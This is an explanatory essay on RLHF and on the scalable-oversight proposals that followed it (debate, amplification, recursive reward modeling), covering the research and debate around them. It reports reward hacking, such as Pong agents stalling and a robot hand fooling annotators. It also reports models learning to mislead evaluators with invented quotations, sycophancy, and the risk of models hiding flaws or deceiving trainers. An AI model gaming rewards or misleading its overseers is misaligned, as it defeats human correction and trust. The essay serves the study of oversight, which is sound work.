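# Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling: extensions of RLHF or breaks from it?

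## How RLHF works and where the human evaluator falls short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody can write as a formula. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work with modern neural networks in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. It later became the standard way to turn a language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

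From 2018 on, several of RLHF's developers proposed schemes for tasks that a person cannot judge well alone. In debate, two AI players argue opposite sides before a judge. In iterated amplification, a model learns from a human who is helped by copies of that model. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants trained with human feedback help a person evaluate the next system. All three belong to scalable oversight, the research on supervising AI systems where unaided people cannot do it reliably. Whether they are a turn away from RLHF, as many accounts hold, depends on what RLHF consists of and which of its defects they repair.

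### The training loop

RLHF starts with a language model and a prompt. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are words. The policy writes two answers, a and b, and a person marks the better one. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r.

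To connect those numbers to the choices, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer a scores 1.2 and answer b scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the reward model predicts about a 69% chance that a person would pick a. Equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

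Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person picked a and 1.17 if the person picked b. The surprising choice produces a larger loss, so it changes the scores more.

Then comes the policy's turn. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human reads anything at this step. Left to run freely, the policy can drift into text unlike anything the labelers ever compared. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who were among the first to carry the loop over to language models, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

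R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy, ρ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely to give an answer as the starting model was, and β is 0.1, that answer loses about 0.23 points. Averaged over answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the range in which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

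### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true score from the agent. Contractors got a description of one or two sentences for each task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The agent kept acting while people compared clips and the team refitted the reward model. The team trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

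With 700 human comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. Human feedback beat the ordinary method on the driving game Enduro, but on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The most persuasive result came from a task that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

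In a side experiment that matters more for what followed, Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the beginning and trained the reward model on those alone. The agents performed poorly and sometimes showed what the team called "bizarre behavior". In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true goal from early play, and the policy then maximized that part. Human error cannot explain this, because every comparison was labeled automatically from the game's real score and was therefore correct. The team concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

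### Four parts

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the policy. To compare RLHF with the later proposals, it helps to split feedback into the evaluator and the material they look at, because a proposal can change the material while keeping the same evaluator. The table shows the resulting four parts for the 2017 experiments and for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

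| Part of the loop | Christiano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement it is | Contractors with a short task description | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test |
| What the evaluator sees | Two clips of one to two seconds | A prompt and four to nine answers to rank |
| How that judgement is modeled | Several networks, fitted to comparisons | One network of 6 billion parameters, fitted to comparisons |
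| How the policy is trained on it | Reinforcement learning, with new comparisons throughout | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, mostly on comparisons gathered beforehand |

Each row can change independently. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes the first row by having an AI system do the judging. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces both the judgement and the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer.

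InstructGPT showed how well the loop can perform when all four parts work. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The reward models also seemed to capture human judgement well. They predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which two labelers agreed with each other. But that accuracy was measured on ordinary answers, so it is weak evidence of how well a reward model will judge the answers a policy produces after being trained to score highly.

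### Optimization finds the reward model's mistakes

Reward hacking means gaining a higher score by exploiting errors in the scoring while the quality of the work stays the same or falls. It requires no ill intent and little cleverness. The top-scoring answer among a thousand may be very good, or the reward model may have badly overrated it. Overrated answers come out on top more often as the search for high scores intensifies.

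Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized policies against the small "proxy" models and checked the results with the gold one. They did this in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

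- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The first curve is a parabola. Real quality rises, peaks at d = α/2β, is back where it began at d = α/β, and keeps falling after that. The proxy score goes on climbing throughout. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

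Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was barely better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their sample questions. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions are noisy, but the pothole's score is a reminder that the gold model is itself only a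 model of what labelers liked. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from that model. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out a second gap, between what labelers choose and what people really want.

Later work has extended these results to some newer methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. They found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, so the fault persists without a separate reward model.

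*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Moving the policy further than the data supports gains nothing and risks a loss. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √log M from log M less clearly, and for the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well. A model again stood in for the people, and the experiments selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a policy.

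Collecting fresh comparisons helps more than enlarging the set of old ones, as the Pong experiment suggested. Gao and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each round corrects the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy has recently started giving, but only as well as the human evaluator can judge them.

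### People approve errors they cannot see

If the evaluator is wrong, a perfect reward model reproduces the mistake. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The annotators judged it from flat images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same to them as moving toward it. More labels from that viewpoint would not have helped.

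An evaluator who sees everything relevant can still check the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize using 60,000 human comparisons, and it learned to copy 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries directly from the source. Labelers nonetheless preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. The researchers admitted that the labelers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers wanted, and that they themselves had failed to catch it.

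Even with no time limit, people in a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Casper and colleagues class such failures as "fundamental", meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. This settles by definition a point that is open to argument. Under their own three-process description, a scheme that helps the evaluator and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged would still seem to count as RLHF.

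*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators tended to favor answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering.

Some of these preferences may barely exist. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants choose between two AI answers and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as their choice, and participants noticed only 9% of the time. This suggests that many choices are weakly held and that asking people for their reasons is a poor check on them. The 91% miss rate is not an error rate for RLHF data, because a real labeling platform records the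 choice before any such swap could happen. Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which few audits would detect. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, and choosing answers by reward model score did no better than choosing at random. Yet the scores of the chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates grew.

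All this concerns evaluators facing whatever a model happens to produce. A worse possibility is that training against their approval makes models better at fooling them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to test it. Their models answered questions about long stories and wrote short programs, two tasks with known right answers. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Correctness barely moved. The evaluators' verdicts did:

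| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

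After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote for themselves. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

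This result from Wen and colleagues no longer looks like the clearest evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the story. The policy saw only its opening, cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it, so the policy could learn only how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had replied to them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

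The re-run covered only one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in the original study were fooled more often, but the claim that a sound RLHF setup caused this has lost its support. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user reactions.

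Together, the two studies nearly test how much an evaluator's access to the evidence matters. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but took the story away again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. With the story restored, training the policy toward approval also moved it toward the truth. The experiment cannot show how much of that came from a better-informed evaluator, because the policy got the story back at the same time.

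## What the inventors of RLHF proposed next, and in what sense it was a turn away

Researchers disagree about whether the inventors of RLHF were abandoning it or trying to repair it when they proposed debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "turning away". Researchers can stop training usable assistants, the chat and coding systems that companies sell, and study problems those products do not yet raise. Or they can stop relying on a human-derived signal, meaning any reward, label or target answer that traces back to human judgement. They can do either without the other. For example, a team that trains toy debaters on the verdicts of human judges has left product work but still relies on human judgement. A company that rewards its coding model only for passing automatic tests uses little human judgement in the reward but is still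 building a product.

Critics who say RLHF research speeds up the AI industry are objecting to product work. The criticism that debate inherits RLHF's central weakness is about human judgement, and it holds only if debate still gets its training signal from people. The most common claim is that the inventors found RLHF insufficient. That could be true even if they never turned away from product work or human judgement, since people often build on methods they find insufficient.

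### Three proposals in one year

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presented debate in May 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented amplification that October, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presented recursive reward modeling in November. The idea of amplification came before debate, which Irving and colleagues found while trying to understand amplification better. Five of the six people who wrote the 2017 RLHF paper co-wrote at least one of the three.

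| Paper | Authors shared with the 2017 paper | What the human does | Use of a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Christiano, Amodei | Decides which debater won | Predicts the human's verdicts, to save time |
| Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | Christiano, Amodei | Splits a question up and combines the answers | None in the experiments, but expected in many applications |
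| Leike and colleagues | Leike, Martic, Legg | Evaluates results with an AI assistant's help | Central at every stage |

The contents of the papers are better evidence of shared methods than their shared authors, because people change their minds. Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how hard they are to supervise. On the easiest, a person can demonstrate the behavior and a model can imitate it. On harder ones, such as the simulated backflip, a person cannot demonstrate the behavior but can recognize success, and they place RLHF here. On still harder tasks, the person needs someone to point out flaws in the answer, then flaws in the criticism, and so on, and debate is the limit of this sequence. To save human time, they would train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 paper, and let it decide most debates. They end by calling amplification and debate "two proposals for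 aligning strong agents based on human preferences".

Recursive reward modeling stays even closer to RLHF. Its first round is ordinary reward modeling from a person's unaided feedback. Leike and colleagues describe it as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling where the original used supervised learning or imitation.

Amplification fits the pattern least well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a method that keeps human judgement, but in their 2018 experiments a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, and the model learned to reproduce target answers without reinforcement learning. They suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the assisted human and training a model to maximize it.

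None of the three papers can have been a retreat from building assistants with RLHF, because in 2018 nobody had yet built one that way. Christiano, Irving and Amodei worked with Ziegler on a 2019 paper that applied RLHF to language models, and Christiano and Leike co-wrote the InstructGPT paper in 2022. These researchers kept developing RLHF for years after proposing its successors, whatever they thought of its long-term prospects.

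### The argument that RLHF came first so that the repairs could follow

Christiano (2023) gives his own account of the sequence in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post defending his work from 2017 to 2020. He writes that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI help, evaluate a model's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the model toward actions that score well. He contrasts this with attempts to write human values down as a formula, or to define a property such as "low impact" mathematically.

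He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate, and because a model might behave well throughout training and then do something harmful too quickly for anyone to correct. His intended remedies included amplification and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. But before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he spoke to were not interested in these deeper difficulties, because they thought training on costly human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons. Nobody could build the remedies either, since all of them involve learning from expensive feedback. He worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

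Christiano's timetable fits this account. He planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by about the end of that year, though both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He writes that Irving was keen from mid-2017 to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. Christiano also says that debate and recursive reward modeling "build directly on RLHF", but he does not include amplification in that sentence, which matches the 2018 papers.

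Older documents mostly support Christiano's account of a consistent plan, though he was answering critics and had reason to find one in his past. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he called RLHF "the most basic thing you can do". It appealed to him because it made plain the underlying assumption that a person can tell which of two behaviors is better.

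OpenAI took the same position in its published strategy, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They wrote that RLHF will probably not be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), but they also called it a "core building block" for the proposals they found most promising. They said RLHF's "fundamental limitation" was its assumption that people can accurately evaluate what AI systems do, and they wanted to overcome it with techniques like recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification. Recursive reward modeling was their main direction at the time.

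OpenAI also did product work and oversight research at the same time. Leike, Schulman and Wu valued its paying customers as a source of varied, realistic tasks for testing alignment methods. They conceded that their plan gave too little weight to interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation. They also conceded that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, but argued that a good signal would be necessary even then. In a talk the following February, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) introduced his broad theme as "scaling RL from human feedback".

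### Leike's bet that checking is easier than doing

Helping the evaluator works only if judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly in 2018, and Leike (2022) defended it at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If it holds, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI system doing the work, and can keep supplying a training signal as tasks get harder. Leike says this property underlies recursive reward modeling and, to some extent, debate.

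RLHF already depended on the assumption that checking is easier than doing, as the backflip task shows. If that assumption turned out to be false, it would undermine both the original method and its successors.

Leike's evidence comes from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two review committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than he suggests, because the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees accepting papers at random at that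 rate would agree more than 60% of the time.

Leike also gives examples where checking is harder than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Few buyers can test a nutritional supplement, and low-quality supplements flood the market. The most serious exception for AI oversight is work designed to get past the checker. An AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Leike also leaves open how much easier checking is when the evaluator cannot safely run the code. In that case, he says, rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

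Leike responds to these limits by setting a smaller goal. He writes that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely", but that it needs to scale only far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems would then help with what comes next. This goal is easier to reach, but it adds the requirement that people be able to judge alignment research, a field in which, as Leike notes, researchers largely disagree about what counts as progress.

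### The case that oversight is a different undertaking

Some of the best evidence for a break comes from the inventors' own papers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei sort training signals into those an algorithm can supply, those a human can supply, and those that are "beyond human". They put RLHF in the second group and the design of a transit system in the third, for which they saw no general method. On this view, RLHF is a way to learn efficiently from good judgements, while oversight research looks for ways to get such judgements when nobody has them.

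Christiano made much the same distinction in the interview with Filan, using the example of an AI system that drafts an infrastructure bill. Producing a bill that scores well is an optimization problem that more computing power helps solve. Predicting which bill would be good for the country is harder, and a person comparing two drafts cannot tell. A researcher could perfect RLHF on everyday requests and learn little about that problem.

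One argument is that safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies, which will train on human feedback anyway because it makes better products, and study the failures RLHF cannot fix. Christiano accepts part of the premise, since he thinks it became increasingly certain that others would have developed RLHF without him. But he replies in the 2023 post that research on fixing a method's flaws goes better once the basic method exists. Few people will work on a speculative flaw in a system nobody has built, and some predicted flaws may never appear. This was a strong reason to work on RLHF in 2017, but it became weaker once every major developer had its own RLHF system.

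Other critics thought RLHF was actively harmful because it hid problems. They argued that it trains away behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that only looks good, so developers lose the symptoms that might have prompted a deeper fix. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them against a deliberately weak evaluator and have a stronger one check the results. Wen and colleagues later did something close to this, using evaluators with little time and questions with known answers. Christiano also argues that without RLHF, developers would cover up most of the same problems by cruder means. His first reply works for researchers who look for hidden problems, but it offers less to a developer whose best evaluator is already being fooled.

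Leike reported some reassuring evidence on this point in his 2022 post. His team compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers, when trained to do so, with the flaws it mentioned when asked for criticism. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggested that models mentioned most of the flaws they could detect. But the gap did not shrink as models grew, which worried him.

The objection about commercial acceleration led to the sharpest exchange. In a comment on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra research investment, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT mattered because it was easy to use and revealed progress that the public had missed.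 He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Both numbers are rough guesses because neither man could observe a world without RLHF.

If the acceleration argument succeeds, it also counts against the later proposals. Christiano expects better feedback from combinations of people and AI to keep making AI systems more useful, so he says this work will face the same objection. Someone who wants safety researchers to stop improving products has no reason to welcome debate or recursive reward modeling as a change of course.

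The most sweeping criticism holds that training on evaluations cannot align very capable AI at all. On this view, RLHF leads nowhere, and work on it weakens what should be a clear warning. Christiano accepts that this would remove most of the benefits he claims, but he finds the supporting arguments incomplete. Almost all of them apply only above human-level ability, and how far above is unclear. He considers it an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. In his view, the existing arguments make this plausible but cannot raise its probability from 50% to 90%. He also thinks that fundamental improvements to RLHF may be feasible. The critics reject RLHF and its proposed repairs for the same reason. On the question of human judgement, they are therefore closer to RLHF's inventors than to anyone who describes the repairs as a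 clean break from it.

Christiano's own research did change direction, though later and further than is usually described. By his 2021 interview with Filan, he thought debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling shared a limit, which was that they could only train a model to do things that break down into pieces a person could handle alone. Learned facts do not always break down that way. A model may have learned the height of the Eiffel Tower from its training data, but someone who has never measured the tower or looked it up can't work out the number by answering a series of simpler questions. By then he was studying training objectives that depend on both a model's answer and why the model gives it.

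He does not defend all work that uses RLHF, however. In the 2023 post, he warns against "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and asks each project to show that it addresses an important failure. Using RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant would not pass that test merely because it uses RLHF. He favors, among other things, training AI systems to answer more correctly where human overseers cannot easily judge the results and no other feedback exists. He also wants researchers to study clear cases in which a model seems to know something that it is not telling them.

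## Recursive reward modeling: AI assistants for the human evaluator

Recursive reward modeling changes RLHF the least of the three proposals from 2018, because it only adds an AI assistant for the human evaluator. Leike and colleagues designed it for results that people cannot judge without help, such as machine code, a large corporate network or the long-term effects of a new gene in an ecosystem.

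### How the recursion works

The first round uses ordinary reward modeling to train an agent, A1, to help with evaluation. In the next round, a person judges the work of a second agent, A2, with A1's help, and those better-informed judgements train the reward model for A2. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the person evaluate agent A(k). The helper might supply background information, summarize long material, answer smaller questions or interpret A(k)'s internal computation.

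Each assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job of the agent it helps evaluate. Leike and colleagues describe the agents one after another for clarity, but they think training them together might work better in practice. All of the agents could be copies of one model.

The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would be slow and expensive, so an assistant summarizes the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and each takes far less writing than a novel.

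Suppose the person gives feedback by comparing pairs, as in RLHF. To train the assistant to summarize plots, the person reads a short story and picks the better of two summaries. Those choices train the assistant through the usual RLHF loop, and the person trains it for the other three jobs in the same way. Then the writing agent produces two novels. The person reads the assistant's four reports on each, perhaps samples a chapter, and prefers the first novel for its plot and characters despite its clumsier prose. That choice becomes one comparison for the writing agent's reward model, which learns to give each novel a single score that serves as the agent's reward.

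Recursive reward modeling divides up the evaluation but not the task. In the novel example, one agent writes the whole book, and no human has to show it how. The scheme changes only one of the four parts of the RLHF loop, the material that the evaluator sees. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that recursive reward modeling needs only human feedback, whereas imitation-based amplification also needs human demonstrations. An agent trained with recursive reward modeling can therefore find ideas that no human would have produced and learn long-term strategies. The overview counts both as possible advantages and possible dangers.

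Leike and colleagues also compare the method to logic, an idea they take from the debate paper. Let φ stand for the person's verdict, simplified to pass or fail. Ordinary reward modeling searches for some piece of work x that passes:

∃x φ(x)

With an assistant that looks for weaknesses, the search is for a piece of work x that passes whatever weakness y the assistant raises:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". Almost every statement mathematicians care about fits this pattern with a finite number of alternations, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the formula describes an ideal case, in which the assistant never overlooks a decisive weakness and the person always judges it correctly.

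### When checking is no easier than doing

The method depends on the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. In their 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues claim this only for many tasks, and they name tasks with very few possible outcomes as an exception. If an agent answers only "yes" when asked whether a contract is enforceable, the evaluator has to work out the answer independently to check it. Leike and colleagues argue that evaluating becomes easier again if the person also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. That works to the extent that people can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

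Recursion also requires that judging the assistance be easier than judging the original work. This is often plausible. For example, confirming a reported bug takes less effort than finding it. But *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the questions may be circular. Evaluating a plan to solve climate change raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

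Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether evaluation keeps getting easier with each further level of critique. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions, to give a verdict after reading two other people's answers (a critique), and to give a verdict after also reading two critiques (a critique of critiques). On mathematics questions from Chinese high-school tests, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

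People at each level, however, could read everything written below them, so some of the gain came from pooling more work. To account for this, the team compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among first-level critics that took about the same total effort. The critiques of critiques beat the vote by between zero and four percentage points on the five tasks, or fewer than three questions out of 64. When people judged the work of AI models that outperformed them, adding a third level lowered their accuracy in three of four settings. AI models that critiqued one another's work gained little at any level. The study trained no models, and better critics might gain more, but it supports one level of help much more strongly than several.

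### Errors that build up and aspects nobody checks

Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. A simple model with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose each round has a 5% error rate of its own, and the next round inherits the previous round's error rate multiplied by a factor c:

e(k) = 5% + c × e(k−1)

| Carry-over factor c | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
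|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 12.5% | 23.8% | 40.6% | 65.9% |

If c is 0.5, the error rate levels off at 10%, but if c is 1 or more, it keeps rising until the evaluation is useless. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for one another's mistakes, which would in effect lower c. They think that if such measures keep the errors bounded, one could argue step by step that the whole chain is safe, as in a proof by induction.

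Errors did build up in an early experiment at OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut novels into short passages and used human demonstrations and comparisons to train GPT-3 to summarize them. They then joined several summaries, had the model summarize those, collected feedback on the results, and repeated the process until a summary covered the whole book. At the upper levels, labelers read only the lower-level summaries, because reading the whole book would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive.

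The best model scored six out of seven on over 5% of its book summaries, but whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the individual steps did. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning a dance, but the model saw only the nearby text and wrote that the request was for her hand in marriage. A labeler at a higher level, who sees only the summary, cannot catch this mistake. Wu and colleagues say that their method counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries serve to help the evaluator. But the model also wrote its higher-level summaries from the lower ones, so the experiment divided the task as well as the evaluation, and not all of its errors are evidence against assisted evaluation.

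The evaluation can also miss something that nobody was assigned to check, even if the assistants do every assigned check correctly. Leike and colleagues warn that the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. The four reports on the fantasy novel, for example, include no check for plagiarism. An agent that copied from published books could score well on plot, grammar, characters and prose, much as OpenAI's 2019 summarization model won labelers' approval by copying sentences. They propose having one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out which checks are missing, but the second agent can also overlook things.

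### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues built one of the first assistants for human evaluators. They collected human-written criticisms of summaries and trained a language model to imitate them. The same model wrote summaries, so that as a critic it would have access to any flaw it could recognize as a writer. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with eight model-written critiques.

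The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. To check that people weren't simply accepting bad suggestions, the team also had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

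This experiment was still far from improving RLHF. The team had first tried to help people compare two answers, which is the judgement RLHF normally uses, but found that task harder to work with. They trained the critic without reinforcement learning, and they did not train a summarizer on the assisted judgements. They named training such a summarizer as a possible next step, followed by critics of critics.

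Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic with RLHF itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those rankings to train the critic.

People training a critic may not know whether a critique has missed a bug that they could not find themselves. The planted bugs solved this problem because a contractor who has just inserted a bug knows what a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs difficult, the team asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. However, most of the training used errors invented by people, which differ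 from the errors models make naturally.

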